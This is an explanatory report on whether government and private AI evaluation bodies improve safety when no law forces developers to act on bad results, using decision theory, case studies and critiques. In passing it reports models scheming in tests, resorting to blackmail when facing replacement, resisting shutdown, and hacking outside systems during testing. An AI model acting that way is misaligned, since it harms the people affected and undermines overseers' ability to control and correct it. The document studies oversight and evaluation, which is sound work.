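# Does AI evaluation capacity matter without binding consequences?

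## What evaluation capacity is, and what would make results binding

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. The companies that train and release AI models, called developers, evaluate their own models. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to run evaluations too, and a few non-profits and start-ups specialise in them. These external evaluators mostly test frontier models, the most capable models of the time, and they regularly find alarming things. But in most countries no law specifies what a developer must do after a bad result, and the people who ran the test can usually only report what they found.

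### What a test involves, and what has to stand behind it

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the first state body in the field, defined evaluations as thorough assessments of a system's "safety-relevant properties". It sorted these into four groups: abilities that would help criminals or terrorists; abilities that could worsen social harms such as manipulation and discrimination; the strength of the system's safeguards; and tendencies that could make people lose control of it, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The institute is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

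Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes several evaluation methods: automated tests of ability; red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave; studies of how much a model helps people do a harmful task; and tests of agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

In April 2026, for example, the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. UK AISI got access and published an assessment within a week. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the testers first set the model "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which it must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden flag. On the expert puzzles, which no model could complete before April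 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. These puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion involves dozens of steps in sequence, so the testers had also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

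The testers could not say from that result whether the model would beat a well-defended target, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. All of their published advice was for organisations that run networks, which they told to install security updates, control who has access and keep logs.

Evaluation capacity is the staff, computing power and other resources that let a body run tests like these when somebody needs them. Kore and Dhawan put UK AISI's early team at a little over 30 technical researchers. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, reports more than 100, along with £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. The amount of computing power can also change a test's result. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the testers' limit of 100 million tokens per attempt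 (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so an evaluator with less computing power would have recorded weaker performance.

Tools and past results also take time to accumulate. UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and evaluators in several other countries now use it. A new score of 73% means little without UK AISI's archive of earlier scores, which shows that the figure used to be zero. The archive also shows trends. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister, reported UK AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

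Access is the one component that an evaluator cannot build for itself. Anyone can test a model already on sale, but by then the public has it too. Testing before release depends on the developer handing the model over, and the most informative tests need a version with its safeguards weakened or removed. Developers frequently supply such versions to the US government's testers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They can also stop providing access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed only after 17 days. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time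 in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

### What can follow from a result

A consequence is binding when it follows from a result and the affected party cannot lawfully refuse it. Much of what people loosely call consequences falls short of that. Suppose the network-takeover finding concerned a model due for release next week. Six situations are possible, in rising order of legal force:

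1. The result stays private. The evaluator tells the developer, perhaps also some officials, and nobody else. By May 2026 CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. NIST, the agency that houses it, hopes that the arrangement will drive "voluntary product improvements".
2. The evaluator publishes it. Customers, journalists and competitors can now read it. Publication is often partial: techUK (2024), a British trade association, explained that UK AISI would release selected portions of its results and hold back proprietary or security-sensitive material.
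3. The developer has promised to act on it. This is a voluntary commitment, and it may include a threshold, a level of capability or risk fixed in advance at which a stated action is due. No authority can enforce the promise as such, and the company that wrote it can rewrite it. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, describes a broad version, a voluntary framework for self-regulation that American technology executives signed in September 2026.
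4. An authority presses without legal force. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) carries a plain case, Narayan's message to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He had no power to make them listen.
5. The law imposes a duty to test. The developer must run evaluations, or publish or report them, whatever they show.
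6. The law imposes a duty to act, or lets an authority block the release. Here, at last, a bad result can stop the model.

People often confuse a duty to test with a duty to act on the results. Under a duty to test alone, a developer could run the network simulation, publish the three successes in ten, release the model the next morning and be in full compliance, because the law would punish only a missing test. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework. It lists separately the lack of a legal right to examine models, the lack of safety evidence before release, and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. Parliament could fill the first two of these gaps and still leave a developer free to release a model that had failed every test.

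A duty to act and a power to block also work differently, although both are binding. If a model crosses a threshold set in statute, the developer must do what the statute prescribes, and no official has to decide. With a power to block, an official must decide whether to use it, and may doubt the evidence, fear a lawsuit, or be under pressure from a minister who wants the investment.

Legal force is also a poor guide to practical effect. The White House's September request had no legal force, but UK AISI still lost its early access for two and a half weeks because of it. CEPA reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons. No law required fixing them, but all were reportedly fixed before the model's release in 2025.

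A binding consequence can also fall on someone other than the developer. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If Parliament added a clause obliging those services to install urgent updates whenever UK AISI found a model with a given level of hacking skill, the evaluation would have a binding consequence for every hospital in the country but not for the model's developer.

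A law could bind ministers in the same way, by obliging them to answer an evaluator's warnings, which they are currently free to ignore. In November 2026 UK AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham did not have to respond, but he asked the institute to publish the letter, quoted it to a parliamentary committee and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI.

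### Where today's bodies stand

UK AISI has never had power over developers. Its founding paper ruled out a regulatory role, disclaimed responsibility for release decisions and said the institute would never designate a system as "safe". The institute has since moved into the Cabinet Office and become several times larger, but the Commons committee found in November 2026 that it still depends on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to new models nor "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

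CAISI's position is similar. It tests models under agreements, the first of them with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported the addition of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The functions on that page include voluntary agreements, evaluations and help with voluntary standards, but not control over releases. The government also began a separate, classified benchmarking process in June 2026.

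The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, is the exception. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a provider to reduce a risk, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In serious cases it can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its tool of first choice and keeps the formal powers for cases the dialogues do not resolve.

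METR, a research institute in Berkeley, tests whether models can replicate themselves without human help, and Apollo Research, a London start-up, looks for deception and scheming in models. Both are private organisations, so neither can compel a developer to do anything.

| Body | What it is | How it gets unreleased models | Its own power when a result shows danger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
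| UK AISI | Government research body, Cabinet Office | Developers' consent | None; it can publish and advise | UK government; Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Unit of NIST, US Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements | None over release; it informs developers and other agencies | NIST |
| EU AI Office | Regulator within the European Commission | Legal power to request access | Can require risk reduction, impose fines, and request restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission; Wilson Sonsini |
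| METR | Non-profit research institute | Developers' consent | None | CEPA |
| Apollo Research | Start-up | Developers' consent | None | CEPA |

Britain has experienced testers but no statute making their results binding, while the EU has a statute but may lack the capacity to enforce it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the group Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget apparently inadequate for the enforcement ahead and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Having the power to recall a model but no way to tell whether it is dangerous is not much better than having only the ability to tell.

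### The question in dispute

The question here is whether a body that can competently evaluate frontier models makes people safer even if no result, however bad, obliges anyone to act, and how much of the safety of a binding rule it provides. Whether binding rules are a good idea is a separate question, since someone can want them badly and still think testing is worth paying for in the meantime. Who should make results binding is also a separate question. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours a narrow law on frontier AI safety but recommends keeping UK AISI out of regulation, on the ground that enforcement would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

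There are five competing views. The first is that results matter only when someone must act on them, because developers racing each other will otherwise ignore them. The second is that testing without consequences does harm, because it reassures people about risky releases and gives governments an excuse to delay legislation. The third is that results help people besides the developer, such as network defenders and ministers. Supporters of this view measure the benefit by the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if it is made after seeing a result rather than before. The fourth is that publicity can substitute for law, because a bad published result hurts a company that needs to keep its customers, staff and investors. The fifth is that skilled testers and years of past scores take time to build up, so capacity built now has readiness value, the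 benefit of already being in place when a law or an emergency calls for it.

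## The view that results matter only when someone must act on them

On this view, even excellent evaluations achieve nothing unless someone must act on the results. If a careful test shows that a model is dangerous and the company releases it on the planned date anyway, nobody is safer than they would have been without the test. The view has a solid basis in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, and some professional evaluators have said something close to it.

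### What a test is worth to someone who will not change course

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the American engineer Ronald Howard explained how to work out what a piece of information is worth before buying it. The buyer estimates how well things should go, on average, if they choose now, and how well they should go if they see the information first, averaging over everything it might turn out to be. The difference is the value of the information. If the buyer would make the same choice whatever the information turned out to be, its value is zero. For example, a shareholder who has sworn never to sell gains nothing from a true tip that the share price is about to collapse.

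The same sum works for an AI model. Suppose a developer has finished a model that has a 4% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it brings 10 units of benefit if it is safe and does 200 units of harm if it is dangerous, and holding it back brings 0. A test flags 80% of dangerous models, but it also raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they make the logic easy to follow. Among a thousand such models, the test would give these results:

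| | Test flags the model | Test does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Safe | 96 | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 128 | 872 | 1,000 |

If developers release all thousand models without testing them, the 960 safe ones bring 9,600 units of benefit and the 40 dangerous ones cause 8,000 units of harm, for a net benefit of 1,600, or 1.6 per model. If developers hold the 128 flagged models and release the rest, the safe releases bring 8,640 and the eight dangerous ones that slip through cause 1,600 in harm, for a net benefit of 7,040, or 7.04 per model. The test is therefore worth 5.44 per model. But if developers release everything despite the flags, the net benefit is again 1.6 per model, and the test is worth 0.

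Of the 128 flagged models, 32 are dangerous, so a flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 4% to 25%. Anyone who counted all the harm would hold back a flagged model, because the expected result of releasing it is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 200, or −42.5.

A test can be useless even to a scrupulous person, because its result may not change the right decision. With these payoffs, releasing a model makes sense whenever the chance of danger is below about 4.8%. If only one model in 200 were dangerous, a flag would raise the chance from 0.5% to just under 4%, and releasing the model would still be right. If one in five were dangerous, even a model with a clean result would be too risky to release. This test can affect a sensible decision only when the chance of danger before testing is between roughly 0.6% and 18%.

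*Comparison of Experiments*, by the statistician David Blackwell (1951), put the idea in a more general form. It defined a decision problem by the actions open to the decider and the loss from each action in each possible state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if it lets the decider do at least as well in every such problem. In the modern version, given in QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, the better experiment gives every Bayesian decision-maker (someone who updates probabilities as evidence arrives) at least as high an expected payoff. This is true exactly when adding random noise to the better experiment's results could reproduce the worse one's. Blackwell proved the equivalence for two possible states, such as safe and dangerous. Other statisticians extended it, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed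 their restriction to experiments with a finite number of outcomes.

A test that is better by Blackwell's standard is guaranteed only to serve a decision-maker at least as well, so it may bring no improvement. Suppose a developer's only possible action is to release. Its expected loss is then the same whether the test is excellent, mediocre or no better than a coin toss. A testing body could double its staff and computing power, and produce better results by Blackwell's standard, without making any difference to a developer that will release regardless.

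Real developers can hold back a flagged model, but in the example a developer would still release it because most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose the developer keeps the whole benefit of a safe release but bears only a tenth of the harm from a dangerous one, 20 units instead of 200. Its expected payoff from releasing a flagged model is then 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20, or +2.5, so it releases the model despite the flag. The developer understands the test result, but holding the model would be better for it only if the chance of danger were above one in three, and the flag raises that chance to only one in four.

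A rule that forced the developer to hold flagged models would make it lose 2.5 on each of the 128 flagged models, or only 0.32 per model over the whole thousand, while everyone taken together would gain 5.44. The developer will not give up the 0.32 voluntarily, so a duty to test alone would leave the total at 1.6. The core of the argument for compulsion is that holding flagged models benefits the public but not the developer.

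### Evaluators who asked for authority

Apollo Research, a London start-up that looks for deception in models, accepted much of this argument in its early days. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes how the founders expected their work to reduce catastrophic risk. They wanted auditors to test finished models and also to examine training plans, deployment proposals, security, and the institutions that make the decisions. But they listed a lack of authority among auditing's limits, because auditors could only make recommendations and developers decided whether to follow them. In the long run, Apollo wanted regulators to be able to enforce safety standards on the advice of auditors.

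The document also lists the assumptions on which the plan depended, including that regulations would require both external audits and action after a worrying result. Apollo wrote that if recommendations do not lead to interventions that improve safety, "there is not much point in doing audits". If the assumptions proved wrong, Apollo was unsure whether auditing would be a good use of talent and time, unless the strategy changed significantly.

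Apollo found developers friendly towards audits in 2023, but it did not expect this to last. More capable models are more profitable to release and also more dangerous, so developers have more reason to release them and auditors have more reason to object. Apollo predicted that if developers can pick their own auditors, they will drive down the price of audits, and quality will fall with it. It wanted regulators to choose the auditors instead.

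This testimony counts against the view that testing is enough, since an evaluator would normally want to say that its tests are useful as they stand. But an evaluator also profits from laws that make evaluation compulsory. Apollo admitted that an auditing organisation may lobby for more regulation when it should be lobbying for good regulation.

The same document describes benefits that don't require a law. An alarming demonstration might persuade officials or the public. A developer that expects an audit may be more careful beforehand. Repeated tests also let researchers learn, before a failure in the real world, whether a technique for making models less deceptive works. In 2023, Apollo held that these effects were real but not enough, which is a milder claim than saying that audits without legal force are pointless.

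*Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society, went further. It drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on evaluations, and with experts on safety rules in industries such as pharmaceuticals. It concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute", and compared AI with medicines. A drug company can help shape the standards for clinical trials, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. On this account, testing AI models under voluntary agreements is like testing a drug against the manufacturer's own standards and then letting the manufacturer decide whether to sell it.

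The institute wanted, in particular, a power to compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation, and a power for regulators to block a release. At the time, three of the four main developers had reportedly failed to give the UK's testers the early access they had asked for. The institute argued that the blocking power would also improve the tests, because a regulator that controls entry to the market can insist on the evidence it wants.

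The worked example helps to explain why rules on access and blocking should be combined. Suppose the law required a developer to withhold any model that a test flags, but let the developer refuse the test. The developer expects 8.8 per model if it releases everything untested and 8.48 if it submits to testing and withholds whatever is flagged, so it would refuse. If the law instead banned the sale of untested models, refusing would bring it 0, and it would submit to testing. A voluntary test with a compulsory consequence is therefore probably the worst arrangement for an evaluator that depends on developers' consent, as UK AISI does.

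The institute's argument is in tension with another claim in the same article, that laboratory evaluations of a model reveal very little about the safety of products built on it. If so, anyone who used such evaluations to decide which releases to block would often block the wrong ones. The institute's answer was to test products in the settings where people use them, working with each sector's regulators.

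The Ada Lovelace Institute's later demands were less categorical. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* describes a 2024 report in which the institute offered blocking as one of several possible powers. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* reports that in 2025 the institute set five tests for a British AI bill, one of which concerned regulators' powers to intervene.

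### Deciding on the action before running the test

Another way to make sure that a result matters is to agree in advance what it will trigger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, argued for it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model.

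His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He had in mind a person with a college education but no relevant expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even keep the model.

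Karnofsky says one benefit of such a commitment is that it gives test designers an "action-relevant goal". They need to find out whether a model is close to the stated capability, and can ignore the many interesting questions whose answers would change nothing. This applies Blackwell's way of thinking, which starts from the available actions and then looks for the experiment that helps to choose between them. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a similar discipline for any organisation that uses AI. It should set a confidence threshold in advance, based on how serious a mistake would be, and take a step only when its confidence that the evidence justifies the step exceeds that threshold. In the paper's worked example, a careful developer would want to be a little over 95% sure that a model was safe before releasing it.

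Karnofsky did not think voluntary commitments would be enough. He expected companies to race towards large commercial opportunities whatever they had promised. He also expected dangerous capabilities to become cheaper, so that more companies would have them and fewer would follow any given set of practices. In the long run he wanted regulation stricter than anything developers would impose on themselves, and probably international coordination too. But he thought 2024 was too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments. Companies would experiment first, industry standards would follow, and lawmakers might be able to write rules based on proven practice in perhaps two years, around the end of 2026.

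### The claim that the necessary rules do not exist

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a post on LessWrong (an online forum used by many people who work on AI safety), uses Apollo's frankness about its assumptions to criticise the whole field. Its writer, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, quotes Apollo's assumptions that regulations will demand audits, and action after bad results, and replies that "There is no such regulation." The writer argues that evaluations make sense only if the law forbids companies to deploy systems with dangerous capabilities, and are otherwise "not worth much". The writer adds that, as far as they know, no external evaluation has ever forced a company to do anything, and that nobody has ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model before deployment because of one. The post also makes a separate argument that evaluators do active harm.

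Someone replied under the post that regulations do exist, and listed the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and laws in Texas and South Korea. That corrects the writer's wording but doesn't weaken the argument much. The California and New York laws require developers of frontier models to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but a developer can publish an excellent framework and still release a model that fails a test. The EU is a better counterexample, because its AI Office can now require a provider to reduce a risk. The writer's complaint still holds in Britain and at the federal level in the United States, where no statute obliges a developer to act on a bad result.

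The lack of blocked models proves less than the writer thinks. Under voluntary testing, no testing body can force a delay, however useful its tests are. A test's value depends on whether its results change what developers do, and the claim that no model was ever "constrained" looks too strong. OpenAI reportedly fixed the weaknesses that UK AISI found in GPT-5, and developers have delayed releases in 2026 without a testing statute.

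The post also quotes METR and UK AISI, which describe their purpose as enabling good decisions and informing policy. Neither statement mentions a ban, though the post presents both as agreeing with its premise. UK AISI has elsewhere described its results as giving governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". Whether governments do intervene is a fair question, but this purpose does not depend on a rule already being in force.

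### Why a changed action need not be a legal duty

The argument for compulsion assumes, often without its supporters noticing, that a result matters only if the developer is legally required to act on it. Decision theory shows only that a result must be able to change somebody's action to have value. A warning that a developer ignores can still greatly help a hospital that updates its computers in response.

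Even if only the developer can act, several changes to the worked example could alter the developer's decision. In the original example, its payoff for releasing a flagged model is +2.5. Each row of this table changes only one thing in that example.

| Change to the example | Developer's expected payoff from releasing a flagged model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.5 | Releases |
| It bears a fifth of the harm instead of a tenth, because victims can sue | −2.5 | Holds |
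| Releasing a flagged model loses it customers worth 3 units | −0.5 | Holds |
| The test's false alarms fall from 10% to 5% | −2.0 | Holds |
| A law bans the release, with a fine of 100 that the regulator imposes one time in ten | −7.5 | Holds |
| The same law, but the regulator imposes the fine one time in fifty | +0.5 | Releases |

Liability for harm is a legal mechanism, but it is not a binding consequence of a test, because it applies after an injury, whatever the test found. Losing customers involves no law. In the row on false alarms, nobody puts any pressure on the developer. Halving the false alarms raises the chance of danger after a flag from 25% to 40%, which is enough to persuade a company that cares about only a tenth of the harm. So in some cases better evaluation capacity can achieve what people expect of a law. But the improvement has to be large enough to cross the developer's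 own threshold, and cutting false alarms from 10% to 8% would not change its decision.

The last row shows that a legal duty may not be enough either. A developer will break the law and pay the fine if the expected fine is smaller than the gain. The law therefore needs a regulator that is willing to punish violations and has enough staff to detect them, and the EU AI Office may not have enough staff.

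A binding rule can make a test worse than having no test. In Blackwell's framework, extra information never makes a decider worse off on average, because they can always ignore it, but someone legally required to act on a result can't ignore it. Suppose the test flags every dangerous model but also 90% of the safe ones. A flag raises the chance of danger only from 4% to about 4.4%, still too low to justify holding the model. Someone free to choose would release the flagged models and get 1.6 per model, as before. A rule to hold every flagged model would allow the release of only 96 of the thousand, all safe, and leave the public worse off, with 0.96 per model.

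Anthropic has met this problem in practice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was one of the first sets of if-then commitments. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy, it reported that telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than expected. On biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer trial that it supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite this doubt. If a statute had attached a duty to the same thresholds, regulators and developers would have had to argue in court about what the tests meant.

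The same review contains the best evidence for compelling companies to act on results. Anthropic met one of its own standards in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, and it judged the cost reasonable. But it expected the protections required at higher levels of capability to be much harder to achieve, and perhaps impossible for one company alone. In February 2026 it replaced its hard commitments with public goals that it will grade itself on. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy included a commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

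So far in the example, a developer that holds a flagged model loses only the gain from releasing it. Suppose competition means that it also loses customers to a rival, a further loss of 5. Releasing the flagged model is now better than holding it by 7.5 instead of 2.5, so bad publicity, a loss of 3, would no longer change the developer's mind. The developer also loses more by keeping a promise to hold the model, just when the promise matters. If a law obliged every competitor to hold flagged models too, most of the loss of 5 would disappear, because the rival could not release its own flagged models to take the customers. Publicity and promises cannot do this, since they affect one company at a time. But the law has to cover the rivals that matter, and Karnofsky worried that patchy enforcement would leave responsible developers at a disadvantage in a global race.

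Karnofsky defended the change at Anthropic in a LessWrong post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the comments, he said his past writing on if-then commitments had always presented them as working through government policy. Another commenter wrote that such regulation had become extremely unlikely, and that the new policy relied on transparency instead. Several readers were angry because they had understood the old policy as a promise to stop. A commenter evidently from METR gave a more modest reason for testing, saying that METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous current models are so that AI does not take the world by surprise and any government that does decide to act can do so sensibly.

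## The view that testing without consequences does harm

By Howard's calculation, a test that changes nobody's decision is worth nothing. Some critics go further and say that testing without binding consequences leaves people less safe than no testing at all. For that to be true, the test must make something worse, for example by leading officials to take the next warning less seriously or the public to believe a model is safer than it is.

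Tests can also do damage directly. According to Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside systems during testing in the summer of 2026. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* describes a security incident at UK AISI, though the institute knew of no real-world harm.

Most critics have a slower kind of damage in mind.

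### Alarms followed by ordinary releases

Anton Leicht's essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, argues that testing without consequences makes people less able to react to bad results. Developers had got used to publishing worrying results alongside a new model and releasing it anyway, and Leicht thinks every such release makes the next bad result easier to ignore. He supports testing, which he calls a cornerstone of safety policy, but fears that evaluators will have used up their credibility by the time a law needs to rely on them.

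Leicht poses a dilemma. If the results show that today's models are seriously dangerous, it is a scandal that companies are releasing them, and evaluators should be loudly and publicly demanding a halt. If the results only show where the technology is heading, and today's models are acceptable, then the dramatic reporting is overblown and gives people good reason to discount a later, more serious warning. Leicht believes the second is true. He imagines a debate about a law that would tie releases to test results, in which opponents point out that evaluators worried about o1 too, and that o1 came out and did no harm.

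Some loss of faith in that situation is reasonable. Suppose testers claim that a flagged model has a 25% chance of being dangerous. An official thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, and that if it is false, a flagged model has only the usual 4% chance. Five flagged models then go on sale, and none causes harm. That would happen about 24% of the time if the claim were true and 82% of the time if it were false, so the official's confidence in the test should fall from 50% to about 23%. This reasoning is sound if a dangerous model would have done visible harm by then. But if the testers meant that models might become dangerous in two years, five harmless releases now are hardly evidence against their claim.

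Leicht also complains that people interpret many test results differently. If a model schemes against its operators in a test, worried readers conclude that it can scheme, and sceptics reply that the testers set it up to do so. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers one such dispute, which followed a critical paper from UK AISI. Researchers at Anthropic defended a study in which models resorted to blackmail. One said the model could always have accepted being replaced, and another, Evan Hubinger, said the team had been entirely open about the artificial set-up. Leicht thinks the incentives make this worse, because a frightening result gets attention for the evaluator and advertises the developer's model as powerful.

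He proposes that each evaluation end in a recommendation, ranging from not releasing the model at all to releasing it without limits, and make clear whether the result concerns this model or the direction of the technology. The recommendation could come from the evaluators or from a neutral body that combines several results. This would let anyone check later whether a particular evaluator had raised a false alarm.

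This would help with the two-year warning, since an evaluator who had recommended release would lose no credibility when the release went well. But UK AISI's founding paper disclaimed any responsibility for release decisions, and Leicht concedes that recommendations push the limits of evaluators' mandates. A developer that overrides a published "do not release" also sets a more conspicuous precedent for ignoring evaluators than one that disregards a table of scores.

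Leicht offers no measurements, and events since then only partly fit his prediction. Test results do sometimes affect a release, as OpenAI's reported fixes to GPT-5 showed. People outside the companies also still pay attention to results. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a METR report in November on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research alarmed people in the field, and some called for new regulation. By then, companies had been releasing models as usual for years despite worrying results. If people had become as used to such results as Leicht feared, the report should have caused less alarm.

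### Who has to prove what

In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, the ControlAI adviser objects to the assumption that a company may keep developing a model until somebody shows it to be dangerous. In 2023 leading experts warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they still disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. The adviser thinks this disagreement is reason enough to stop, and that a company wanting to continue should first have to prove that its research will not kill everyone. Under external evaluation, charities and public bodies instead spend their own money looking for danger, and the company carries on if they find none. Tests before release may also come too late, because many experts expect the worst risks to arise while a model is still in development.

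A commenter on the post replied that evaluators have not shifted the burden of proof. In common-law countries a company may do whatever the law does not forbid, so people who want AI regulated already have to persuade legislators, usually against heavy lobbying. The commenter compared this with the history of medicines in the United States. At first people could sell whatever they liked. Regulation then grew for decades until, in 1962, the government made manufacturers prove that a drug was both safe and effective before selling it. Public outcry over a disaster and the existence of earlier rules both helped make that possible. The commenter expects evaluations to be part of any similar system for AI.

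That is a good answer to the charge that evaluators shifted the burden, but the adviser's main point is about where the burden should lie. On that question, the two sides differ mostly over what share of AI models they expect to be dangerous before any testing. In the example of the thousand models, the test was worth running when 4% of models were dangerous but useless when 20% were. Someone who thinks the true share is closer to 20% will see little point in testing models one by one.

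Placing the burden of proof on developers could also amount to a ban on powerful models. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but cannot show that it has no more. If they are right, no developer could prove a powerful model safe by testing it, and the ban would last until somebody invents another kind of proof. The adviser would be content with that, since ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The commenter was "deeply sympathetic" to a pause but thought it had little chance, and preferred to prepare for rules that might pass.

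### Effort that could have gone into law

The adviser also complains that evaluation diverts money and people from the campaign for binding rules. Evaluation has become the obvious job for anyone who wants to work between technical research and policy. On the adviser's account, it also suits employees and funders who worry about extinction but would rather not say so in public. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes a related argument in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*. People once hoped that test results would shock lawmakers into acting. Elmore thinks the public knows too little about frontier AI for that, so results must come with recommendations, policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied that experts also use evaluations to track what is happening.

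Governments could be distracted in a similar way. In the law review article *The Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that describing AI evaluation in the language of standards can obscure important policy decisions. For instance, a minister who promises better testing standards has not yet decided who may release which AI systems.

Nobody has shown how much campaigning was lost. Most people who build cyber ranges for UK AISI would probably not be lobbying Parliament otherwise, and a government that cancelled the institute's budget would be unlikely to give the money to ControlAI. The argument is stronger for philanthropic money, which could easily go to campaigners instead. But the adviser recommends giving that money to ControlAI, and so has an interest in the answer, just as evaluators do.

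ControlAI's own practice also weakens the claim. The adviser says that ControlAI now rarely cites the evaluators and prefers the research group Palisade's report on resistance to shutdown and Anthropic's results on blackmail, both of which came from tests. A reader who agreed with much of the post suggested that the money for METR and Apollo should have gone to Palisade. These complaints are about which tests are persuasive. Some commenters also credited evaluators with helping to get existing AI laws passed.

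### Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

The charge of dependence is better supported. Developers decide whether and when evaluators get access, and what they must keep secret. The adviser quotes METR's chief executive, who said in an interview that METR's work up to then had not provided "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal authority to alert anyone. The adviser also reports hearing from insiders that they cannot criticise companies publicly without losing access. That evidence is second-hand and anonymous, but the incentive is clear. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, another LessWrong post, makes the related complaint that developers control what external evaluators examine and how reports present the findings.

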